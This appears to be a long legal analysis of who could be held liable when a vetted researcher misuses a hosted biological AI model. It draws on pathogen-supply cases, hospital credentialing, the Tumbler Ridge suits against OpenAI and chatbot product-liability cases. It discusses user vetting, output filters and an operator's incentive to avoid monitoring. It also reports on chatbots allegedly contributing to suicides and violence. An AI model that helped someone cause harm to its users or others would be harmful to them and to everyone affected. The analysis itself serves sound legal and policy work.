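In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from ATCC. He used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory and his employer's registration number. ATCC sent the vials, but Harris had telephoned to ask why they were taking so long, and his manner made an ATCC employee suspicious enough to alert the authorities. The police recovered the vials before anyone was harmed.

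Prosecutors then found little to charge Harris with. Buying plague bacteria was legal, and possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification did not become an offence until 2001. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud for lying to get the bacteria and received 18 months' probation.

There were no victims to sue ATCC, but a suit would have had some merit. ATCC chose to send plague bacteria to a stranger after checking little more than his paperwork, which is a clearer positive act than leaving a freezer unlocked. ATCC would have argued that it had followed the law and that Harris had deceived it.

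Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, a laboratory had to register with the government before sending or receiving a listed agent, and both the sender and the recipient had to document each shipment. These rules had a large gap, because a laboratory that already held an agent and never shipped it did not have to register. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the controls to possession and added security checks on individuals, creating the Federal Select Agent Program in roughly its present form.

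The change matters to victims because American courts often treat breaking a safety rule as proof, or at least evidence, of negligence. If a collection repeated ATCC's mistake today, someone harmed as a result could cite the rule it broke.

### ATCC's exports to Iraq and the veterans' lawsuits

ATCC had also sold to customers whose affiliations were real. It sent two shipments of anthrax to Iraq in the 1980s, according to Fox News' *Types of Biological Samples Given to Iraq*. One went in May 1986 to the University of Baghdad, which UN inspectors later linked to Iraq's biological weapons programme. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent samples too, and Fox News' *U.S. First Aided Iraq With Biological Samples* reports that the stated reason was medical research.

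The US government had approved the sales. In *IRAQI BIOWEAPONS MADE IN VIRGINIA* (2003), Nancy Wysocki, a vice-president of ATCC, says that ATCC could not have shipped anything unless the Commerce Department had approved every request. Official approval helps a defendant in a negligence case, but in American law it doesn't usually decide the case, because a regulator's requirements may be only a minimum.

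Veterans of the 1991 Gulf War sued American suppliers over illnesses they blamed on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Veterans Sue 11 U.S. Firms, Blame Them for Desert Storm Disabilities* describes a Texas lawsuit by 26 veterans seeking more than $1 billion. *Coleman v. Alcolac, Inc* (1995), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, appears to concern the same litigation and lists the culture collection ATCC among the companies facing claims of negligence, strict liability and product liability.

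No published ruling seems to have held ATCC liable, and it is unclear how the claim against it ended. By 2020 the only defendants left were the chemical manufacturer Alcolac and a company called Rhodia. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Adams v. Alcolac, Incorporated* (2020) describes how the veterans lost to both companies after 26 years.

Alcolac sold 538 tons of a chemical used in textiles and ink that can also be made into mustard gas. The buyer said it was for the textile industry in western Europe, but it ended up in Iraq. The Texas courts rejected the negligence and product claims because the veteran whose suit served as a test case could not show that the gas he encountered contained Alcolac's chemical.

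The veterans then sued under a federal law on assisting terrorism, which excludes injuries from acts of war, and also alleged a conspiracy. The judges accepted that misuse might have been foreseeable, but a conspirator must share the unlawful purpose, and the veterans conceded that Alcolac might not have known the chemical was going to Iraq. A victim of a vetted user would similarly struggle to show that an operator joined a conspiracy, unless the operator knew what the user intended.

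A claim against ATCC would have been even weaker. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2009) refused to presume that any veteran's disease came from biological weapons, because nobody had shown that Iraq used them in the war. Even if ATCC's sales were careless, the veterans would have had no injury to connect with them.

### Pirbright and purely economic loss

In August and September 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock near Pirbright in Surrey, England. The virus came from a site that housed laboratories belonging to the Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research body, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. Farmers alleged that the virus had escaped through faulty drains. Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* quotes Iain Anderson, the head of an official review, who called the outbreak "an avoidable event that should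 never have happened".

Fourteen farming businesses sued the institute, Merial and the government department that had licensed them. Seven had lost animals to the cull of infected and exposed livestock. The other seven had healthy animals but could not move, sell or export them because of emergency restrictions across Great Britain. They claimed for lost sales and milk, extra feed, and animals that grew too fat or too thin during the restrictions.

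Mr Justice Tugendhat (2009), in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, records that the institute and Merial paid the farmers whose animals were culled the full sum they claimed, although both thought it was inflated. They would not admit liability, because each defendant believed that any blame belonged to one of the others. A university, an operator and a developer could easily take the same positions after an outbreak. It is encouraging for victims that the dispute did not prevent payment here, but the claims were small compared with those from a human epidemic, and the institute and Merial could afford them.

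In March 2009, Tugendhat dismissed without a trial the claims of the farmers with healthy animals, even though he assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratories had been negligent. *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by Old Square Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the institute, sets out his reasons.

Most of the losses were *purely economic*, meaning that the farmers lost money without injury or damage to their property. English law generally excludes such losses from the duty of care. The farmers argued that an animal in poor condition is damaged property. The judge thought some of the animals might qualify, but rejected this part of the claim because the harm came from the government's restrictions and not directly from the virus. The claims in nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher* (the English rule of strict liability for dangerous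 things that escape from land) also failed.

Judges draw this line because an outbreak causes losses to so many people. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, a 1966 case about an earlier escape of the virus, the judge listed hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed among those who might suffer. The auctioneers who brought that case lost. If the Pirbright farmers had won, courts would have found it hard to explain why hauliers and auctioneers could not sue as well. Mondaq (2009) called the Pirbright decision reassuring for liability insurers.

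The rule is harsh on people whose businesses fail through somebody else's carelessness. The farmers with healthy animals recovered nothing, and the judge ordered them to make interim payments of £820,000 towards the three defendants' legal costs. Nobody appealed.

Many American courts apply a similar rule. The California Supreme Court, for instance, held in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away.

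In a human outbreak, someone who caught the disease could claim medical bills and lost wages, because those follow from a physical injury. A waiter who stayed healthy but lost a month's pay when the restaurant closed probably could not. Suppose $800 million of the $2 billion in the invented case comes from illness and death, and the other $1.2 billion is purely economic. Excluding the economic losses cuts the operator's 25% share from $500 million to $200 million, still nearly three times the $70 million it can pay. But the injured victims would no longer have to share that money with people whose losses were purely economic. If the operator were the only party that could pay, they would receive almost 9 cents for each dollar of loss instead of 3.5.

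### From a stored organism to a hosted model

Several facts from these cases apply to a hosted model as well:

- The operator has chosen to run something dangerous. Granting a researcher access is a positive act, so victims could use section 302B much as Stevens's widow did.
- Strangers can't protect themselves. They don't know who is using the model and have no way to avoid an outbreak that follows from it.
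- Approved people can be the threat. Ivins had valid access and the University of Baghdad was a real university, so a genuine affiliation is limited evidence of good intentions.
- The losses spread in the same way. A court that follows the Pirbright decision would exclude purely economic loss whether the outbreak began with a broken drain or a computer.

Other facts do not carry over, and most of them help the operator:

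- Like the revolver in *Hartwell*, anthrax and plague are dangerous in themselves, whereas a model is not. The anthrax attacker also had to do more work on the stolen bacteria, but the bacteria were already lethal.
- Not every model would count as ultrahazardous. A court might accept that description for a tool at the top of the NTI scale, but it is hard to see one accepting it for a program that predicts whether two proteins interact.
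- The Florida ruling is about *unauthorised interception*. A vetted user with a valid login doesn't intercept anything, so victims would have to extend the duty from guarding a material to supervising its permitted use. The claims against Battelle over hiring and monitoring point that way, but no court decided whether Battelle had been careless.
- A flask of bacteria can leave genetic traces in a victim's body. Information from a model may leave none, though an operator's logs could show who asked for what, which USAMRIID's inventories could not.
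- Federal law now says who may hold or receive a listed pathogen. Victims of a misused model would have no equivalent rule to rely on, and would have to persuade a court what a careful operator should have done.

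## How vetting and monitoring users affect the operator's liability

Vetting and monitoring users can help an operator show a court that it was careful. But they also give the operator information about those users, and most of the claims a victim could bring depend on what the operator knew or should have known. Victims could use *Stevens* to argue that the operator owes strangers a duty of care. Courts have also held defendants responsible for lending a dangerous object, granting hospital privileges to an incompetent doctor, failing to control a prisoner and selling information to a killer. None of these rules fits a hosted biological model exactly.

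### Negligent entrustment

The usual example of *negligent entrustment* is lending a car to a drunk friend. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the victim has to prove that the defendant supplied something for another person to use and knew or had reason to know that this person was likely to use it dangerously, and that this use caused the injury.

In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother in Missouri called a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother to sue for negligent entrustment, even though a federal law protects gun sellers from most claims over their customers' crimes.

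The telephone call was crucial because a defendant has "reason to know" of a danger only if it already has facts that would alert a reasonable person. It doesn't have to look for those facts, but an operator that vets its users does look for them. If the operator called a researcher's colleague, heard that the researcher had talked about hurting people, and granted access anyway, it would be in much the same position as the gun shop.

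Section 390 covers physical things that one person supplies to another, but the user of a hosted model receives only answers. Victims might do better with section 308, which covers letting someone use a thing, or take part in an activity, that stays under the defendant's control. It also applies if the defendant *should* have known of the danger, which is easier to prove. So an operator that keeps a model on its own machines, which is normally the safer choice, may be easier to sue under this rule than a developer who gave the model away.

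### Negligent credentialing

Hospitals vet doctors much as enclaves vet researchers. Many doctors who operate in American hospitals are not employees. A committee reviews their training and record, and the hospital then grants them privileges, meaning permission to treat patients and carry out particular procedures there. In most states, a patient can sue the hospital for *negligent credentialing* if it granted privileges carelessly. The patient generally has to show that the doctor's treatment was negligent, that a reasonable hospital would not have granted the privileges, and that the injury would not have happened if the hospital had refused.

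Mary Larson suffered complications after gastric bypass surgery at a Minnesota hospital in 2002. She and her husband sued the surgeon, and the hospital for giving him privileges. In *Larson v. Wasemiller*, Justice Hanson (2007) held for the Minnesota Supreme Court that state law allows the claim against the hospital. He treated it as an extension of older rules that require hospitals to protect patients from other people and employers to take care when hiring. He counted at least 27 states that already recognised the claim and two that had rejected it outright. American Medical News (2007) names those two as Delaware and Kansas.

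Hanson held that a hospital can be negligent because of what it should have known, rejecting the hospital's argument that only its committee's actual knowledge mattered. By that reasoning, an operator that never asked the obvious questions could not use its ignorance as a defense. The Larsons also pointed out that the worst doctors are the least likely to have enough insurance. A researcher who owes $2 billion is even less likely to have enough.

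Duty is harder to establish for victims of a vetted researcher. An association of defence lawyers told the Minnesota court that credentialing protects the public in general, and that nobody can sue over a duty owed to everyone. Hanson answered that hospitals owe a duty directly to their patients. People who catch a disease in an outbreak are not the operator's patients or customers, so they would need a case like *Stevens* to establish that the operator owed them a duty.

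Some courts have refused to recognise negligent credentialing claims against hospitals. The Arkansas Supreme Court did so in 2012, partly because state law already provided for doctors to review each other's competence, according to Horty Springer's *Paulino v. QHG of Springdale (Summary)*. That reason would not help an operator unless a statute set up a similar review of people who use biological models. Kentucky's highest court also refused because it saw no need for a new tort, according to Justia's *Lake Cumberland Regional Hospital, LLC v. Adams* (2017). Critics of the claim had warned that it would leave patients with fewer options for care, according to the American Medical Association's *State high court halts new way to bring liability lawsuits*. An operator could similarly argue that fear of lawsuits might lead it to turn away honest researchers from small or little-known institutions.

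Minnesota law also protects hospitals by keeping a credentialing committee's own records secret, so a patient who sues has to find the same facts elsewhere. One judge in *Larson* complained that this hides the most obvious evidence from the person who has to prove the case. Enclave operators seem to have no similar protection, so victims of a misused model could demand the operator's interview notes, its alerts and any emails in which staff argued about whether to admit the researcher.

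### Failing to control a dangerous person

The leading English case is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970). Prison officers had taken a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and allegedly went to bed instead of supervising them. Seven of the boys took a yacht and damaged another nearby. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Home Office could owe a duty of care to the owner of the damaged yacht.

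Broadly, the victim has to show that the defendant had control over the wrongdoer, that the defendant should have foreseen this kind of harm if it didn't use that control, and that the victim was at particular risk. Lord Diplock limited those at particular risk to people with property near the island that the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping.

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co*, in which boys escaped from their supervising officers and damaged a yacht, is a poor fit for an enclave. The officers had legal custody of the boys, whereas an operator controls only a researcher's account and can't restrict where the researcher goes. The yacht was also moored close to the island the boys escaped from, while the victims of an epidemic could be anywhere.

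English victims might have a better chance relying on *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal about vandals who set fire to an empty cinema. The owners won because they had no reason to expect a fire. But Lord Goff said that someone who negligently creates a source of danger may be liable if other people foreseeably set it off, and gave the example of fireworks stored in an unlocked shed. A victim would have to persuade the court that a biological model is more like the fireworks than the empty cinema, which seems plausible for a high-risk model.

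### Selling information to a killer

In the summer of 1999, a New Hampshire man called Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an internet information broker, to find out about Amy Boyer. For $204, after a refund, he obtained her social security number and her home and work addresses. A subcontractor had found out where she worked by telephoning Boyer and lying about who was calling. In October, Youens drove to her workplace, shot her dead and killed himself.

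In *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court said that private citizens generally don't have to protect others from crime, but recognised an exception for defendants whose own conduct creates a special temptation and opportunity for it. An information broker therefore has to take reasonable care if selling personal information creates a foreseeable risk of a crime against the person it concerns. The court held that stalking and identity theft were foreseeable enough to create this duty, especially where the broker did not know the client or the client's purpose.

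That last point should help an operator that vets its users properly. However, Docusearch had Youens's name, address, telephone number and credit card details, and still knew nothing useful about him. The NTI checks for a hosted level 3 tool don't include asking why the person wants it. If that person turned out to be a killer, the operator's position would be uncomfortably close to Docusearch's. (The police later learned that Youens had a website about stalking and killing Boyer, so an internet search might have been enough to expose him.)

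*Remsburg* also involved a single named target, and the court could point to national figures on stalking. There is no similar record of vetted researchers using hosted models to kill people. An operator could argue that such a crime was unforeseeable, but the argument would be less convincing because its application process exists to prevent that crime.

### What a court would expect of a careful operator

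Once a court accepts that the operator owed a duty, the victim has to prove breach. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's approach from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this approach, a defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent.

Suppose an extra check on each applicant would cost the non-profit in the invented case $200,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of the $2 billion disaster by one in 5,000. The expected saving is $400,000 a year, so leaving out the check would be careless. If the check reduced the chance by only one in 20,000, the expected saving would be $100,000 a year, and the operator could reasonably leave out the check. Nobody knows these probabilities, so lawyers would use expert witnesses to argue about them.

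A court would probably look at four parts of the operator's work, starting with how it admits researchers. The operator has a good defence if it accepted forged papers that would have fooled any reasonable reviewer, but not if it admitted someone who left a question on the application form unanswered. It may also have to check that a researcher it properly admitted two years ago still works at the same place.

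Output screening is harder to judge because the technology is immature. A court is unlikely to blame an operator for missing a design that no available tool could have recognised, but it might well blame one that switched off a working filter because users complained. OpenAI's decision to leave real-time blocking off one version of GPT-Rosalind would fall in between. OpenAI could defend that choice as a sensible trade-off for qualified scientists, but it would then have to show that its vetting and later review worked.

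Logs are useful only if somebody reviews them, and how often they should be reviewed depends on the risk. A monthly review may be fine for a tool that predicts whether two proteins interact, but not for one trained on data about dangerous pathogens.

An operator is probably most exposed to liability in how it responds to alerts, because an alert shows that it was warned about a particular person. Most alerts are false, however. If one of an enclave's 5,000 users is malicious, and its software flags that user but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 50 of the 51 flagged users will be innocent. A jury that has just heard about an outbreak may find that hard to keep in mind. But a person can review all 51 accounts, so the operator of a small enclave can't easily use the volume of alerts as an excuse, as a company with hundreds of millions of users might.

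Showing that it followed industry custom would help an operator but would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

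The operator would also have trouble showing what others do. Carter and Butchello report that GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, asks for an institutional email address and agreement to its terms, while Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3. Neither is much of a guide to running a high-risk biological model.

Courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so both sides would probably cite the NTI framework. The victims would say that the operator had skipped a recommended check. The operator would reply that Carter and Butchello call their guidance non-prescriptive and expect developers to adapt it. That reply is harder to make for an operator that adopted the lighter vetting the framework allows for hosted tools but ignored the oversight meant to accompany it. Unless a legislature enacts a safe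 harbour, even full compliance with the framework would leave some risk of liability.

An operator's own rules can count against it too. American courts often let a jury hear that a defendant broke its internal policy, although the policy doesn't set the legal standard. An operator that promises to investigate every alert within a day, but takes a month, may look worse than one that promised less. Promising nothing isn't safe either, because a plaintiff could easily attack a company that had no policy on alerts.

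### Lawsuits over users whose accounts a company had flagged

A mass shooting in Canada is now a major test of what follows when an operator's monitoring flags a user. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and continued to use the chatbot.

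OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, now face 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the provincial government (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected this advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has said that the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

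Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death law could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

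On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone and that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with a chatbot. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations with practical advice on weapons and explosives stay out of public view for now.

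OpenAI had argued, in part, that a federal law limiting disclosure of electronic communications let it keep the logs secret, but the judge held that it had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. An operator should therefore expect its logs to be disclosed if a user commits a serious crime. A judge would probably seal any dangerous biological details, but would be less likely to seal evidence that staff had seen a warning and done nothing.

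The plaintiffs' main precedent on duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapists at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they realise, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. The widower of a woman killed at the school argues that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

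OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument on that point, but the broader question is whether courts should create a similar duty for AI companies. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2026) thinks they should, at least where software has flagged a conversation and people have reviewed it. She points out that AI companies have weaker obligations of confidentiality than therapists do, so a warning would be less of a breach. But she accepts that even therapists are bad at predicting violence, and that often nobody can say who the victim will be. The second problem would be severe in an outbreak.

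Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit filed in March 2026 by the father of a man who killed himself after forming what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. The victim was the user, so the case is less useful to people harmed by someone else's use, but it raises the same question of how many alerts a company can leave unanswered before it is liable.

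Other suits depend less on warnings. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites NPR's count of more than 30 earlier cases against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in one of them, a federal judge let a family continue with a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. However, OpenAI had asked for that case to be dismissed or paused while it dealt with a related case in state court, so the decision shows little about a company's duty to strangers.

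The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to argue that OpenAI should have called the police about something the shooter might do with a gun. Victims of a misused biological model could make the more modest argument that the operator should have stopped supplying the dangerous tool. It could have suspended the account and called the university. An operator that has checked a user's identity should also be able to keep that user from opening another account after a ban, so it would have a much weaker excuse than OpenAI has if it let the same person back in.

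### Whether liability discourages monitoring

If alerts are such good evidence for victims, an operator might decide it is safer not to have any. A similar incentive arose from *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would probably have escaped liability. Congress reversed that result the following year, partly to avoid punishing companies for trying to remove harmful material.

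Some invented numbers show how the problem could arise for the non-profit. Suppose that without monitoring there is a 1% chance of the disaster over the enclave's lifetime, and monitoring cuts this to 0.5%. Suppose also that monitoring raises the operator's chance of losing the resulting lawsuit from 20% to 60%, because victims can then show the jury an ignored alert. The operator can pay at most $70 million:

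| | Chance of disaster | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Operator's expected payment | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1% | 20% | $140,000 | $20 million |
| Monitoring | 0.5% | 60% | $210,000 | $10 million |
| No monitoring, if courts treat that as careless | 1% | 60% | $420,000 | $20 million |

Monitoring halves the expected harm to the public, but in the first two rows it raises the operator's expected damages by $70,000, not counting the wages of the people who read the logs.

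The last row gives the reply to this argument. If a court regards the failure to monitor as negligent in itself, an operator that doesn't monitor is worse off than one that does. Lior warns that too broad a duty could lead companies to stop monitoring, but she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance when there is clear evidence of serious harm. *Larson* and section 308 support her, since the standard in both includes what the defendant should have known. The reply is particularly strong for an enclave, because the ability to monitor users is one of the main reasons to host a risky model in one.

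It is less reassuring for operators that monitor honestly and make mistakes. A jury can understand an ignored alert in a few minutes, but it takes an expert to explain the absence of a monitoring system. Victims of an operator that kept no logs may also struggle to prove that the researcher used its model at all. Courts can tell a jury to draw its own conclusions if a defendant destroyed records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, but usually not if the records never existed. So there is probably some advantage in knowing less, and the table would look different if the unmonitored operator's chance of losing were only 25%.

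### Aiding and abetting terrorism

If the attack was an act of international terrorism, US nationals may have a federal claim that doesn't depend on a duty of care. The Anti-Terrorism Act, which the Gulf War veterans used against Alcolac, allows victims to recover three times their losses. Since 2016, they have also been able to sue anyone who aided and abetted the attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". This second claim requires that an organisation on the US government's list of foreign terrorist groups committed, planned or authorised the attack, so it would not cover an attack by a researcher acting alone out of a private grudge.

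The Supreme Court interpreted this part of the Act narrowly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the Islamic State used their services and did too little to remove it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and failing to stop someone does not normally count as helping them.

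Unlike Twitter, an enclave operator chooses each user. Thomas also left open the possibility of liability for someone who sells a terrorist group sufficiently "dangerous wares", which might describe a high-risk biological model. But the operator would still have to act knowingly. If a researcher hid a link to a terrorist group, carelessly failing to find it would not meet that standard.

Businesses that sell ordinary goods can still face liability under the Act. Hundreds of Americans harmed in attacks in Iraq have sued AstraZeneca, Pfizer and other drug and device makers, alleging that they gave free goods and cash to win contracts from the Iraqi health ministry while a militia controlled it. After *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court told the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to reconsider its decision to let the case continue. In January 2026 the appeals court again allowed it to continue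 (Serebrov, 2026, *Drug, device makers could still be liable for terrorist attacks*). The plaintiffs have not yet proved their allegations at trial.

Those allegations concern direct dealings with a particular institution, which is closer to what an enclave does than opening a social media account for anyone who asks. An operator that checked applicants against the government's terrorist list, found that a listed group controlled a laboratory and approved it anyway would face a serious risk of liability under the Act. If the check found nothing, the operator would have good evidence that it did not know of any such control.

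## The model developer and liability for information

Claims against an operator depend mostly on what it knew about its users. A developer that trains a model for someone else to run may never learn who those users are, but it knows what the model can do and which safeguards it left out. Victims would have to base their case against the developer on those design choices.

### When somebody else controls access

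In the invented case, the company that developed the model has a good defence to a claim about careless vetting, because it did not admit the researcher and could not have closed the account. Florida's "zone of risk" test, which Stevens's widow relied on, applies only to a defendant in a position to control the risk. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida repeated that condition in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a case about a chatbot.

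The developer still controlled part of the risk, because it chose the training data, ran the safety tests and picked the operator. If it learned from its tests that the model would be unusually helpful to an attacker and didn't tell the non-profit, victims could argue that the non-profit would have vetted people more strictly had it known. A developer that shared the results would be at much lower risk of liability. American law often lets the supplier of a dangerous thing warn a competent intermediary instead of every user, if it can reasonably rely on the intermediary to act on the warning.

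Developers can also be liable as makers of a component. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that the underlying model was first built there and that Google supplied essential cloud computing. Judge Conway allowed the claim against Google to proceed. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into a finished product and this made the product defective. Merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. So a developer whose engineers helped set up the enclave would be easier to sue than one that had no dealings with the operator.

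A developer's liability is less clear when its model is used in another country. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and considers the American developer's liability unsettled.

If the developer is also the operator, as OpenAI is for GPT-Rosalind, it can't blame anyone else's vetting. A jury can also consider what the company knew about the model together with what it knew about the user. In the invented case, a company in both roles would bear both shares of fault, 30% or $600 million, instead of $100 million. Victims would probably prefer this, because a large AI company can pay far more than the non-profit's $70 million. But the larger liability also gives a developer a reason to have a small non-profit operate its riskiest model.

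### Whether a model is a product

Victims would want to treat the model as a defective product because a product liability claim would not require a special relationship with the developer. Florida, for example, has let injured bystanders bring strict product liability claims since 1976. But these claims apply only to products, and can be brought only against defendants in the business of supplying them.

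The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. A copy of a model's weights that a company sells to laboratories might qualify. A hosted model is less likely to, because the user never receives a copy. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. A non-profit that gives scientists free access could also argue that it isn't in the business of selling anything.

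Some courts decide whether software is a product by looking at what the victim is complaining about. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned the way it worked, not any ideas it contained. Conway followed this approach in *Garcia*. She held that the chatbot app was a product for claims arising from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

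Victims of a misused biological model should base their claims on a missing filter rather than on the sequence the model produced. The developer would reply that the sequence caused the harm. That argument failed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

*Garcia* is not a strong precedent, however. Conway was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and it settled before she reached the merits, according to Mondaq. California may provide a better precedent. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups suits against OpenAI from around the state, but the court does not seem to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. Many of the chatbot suits are about harm to the user, so a closer comparison is Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI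 Foundation* (2026), a complaint in which a woman alleges that a ChatGPT user stalked her. She claims strict product liability and negligent entrustment.

### What would make a model defective

A model that gave the researcher what they asked for has not malfunctioned, so victims would have to show that its design was defective even when it worked as planned.

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. One is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is hard to apply to a tool that ordinary consumers never see. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether failing to use it made the product unreasonably unsafe. The second test weighs costs against benefits, so it is much closer to negligence than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

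Suppose the developer could have cut the chance of the $2 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000 over the model's life. The expected saving is $1.5 million. If the only way to do this was to leave out all data on viruses, at a loss of $10 million in honest research, the original design was reasonable. If an output filter costing $500,000 would have worked equally well, the design was probably defective. The parties would mostly argue about whether such a filter existed.

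Victims could cite OpenAI's mainstream models as evidence that a safer design existed for the version of GPT-Rosalind without real-time blocking. OpenAI would answer that vetting researchers is part of the design.

Prescription drug law offers some support for that answer. Under the *Restatement*, a drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that is too dangerous to sell over the counter can therefore be acceptable as a prescription drug. But not all courts accept this rule, and it mostly compares a patient's risks with the same patient's benefits. When a vetted researcher misuses a model, the victims are strangers who did not benefit directly from the researcher's access.

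A manufacturer also has to consider some uses that it didn't intend. Carmakers, for instance, have to design for crashes. Courts are less willing to make manufacturers plan for serious crimes, and two cases about terrorism came out differently:

- In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser companies over the 1993 bombing, arguing that they should have made their products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court rejected the claim. The fertiliser was safe for farmers, and the bombers had changed it into something else.
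- In the *September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too weak. Hijackings were a known danger, and a stronger door might have kept the hijackers out.

Most biological models are more like the fertiliser, since an attacker would need to do a lot of laboratory work before they could hurt anyone. The Boeing case is more useful against a developer that switched off an existing safeguard on a high-risk model. The developer's own access restrictions would also make it hard to call misuse unforeseeable.

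### The mushroom guide and the murder manual

Even if a model is a product, the developer can argue that the law protects the information it supplies. Two older cases about books show the range of possible answers.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them. It held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, and that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

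However, the judges accepted that aeronautical charts are products, as other courts had held, because a chart is a technical tool like a compass. They suggested that software might also be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". A program that predicts protein structures is arguably more like a chart than a book. But this comparison would be most useful to someone hurt by a wrong prediction, such as a patient in a drug trial. It would be less useful to the victims of an attack, because the model's correct predictions would have contributed to their injuries.

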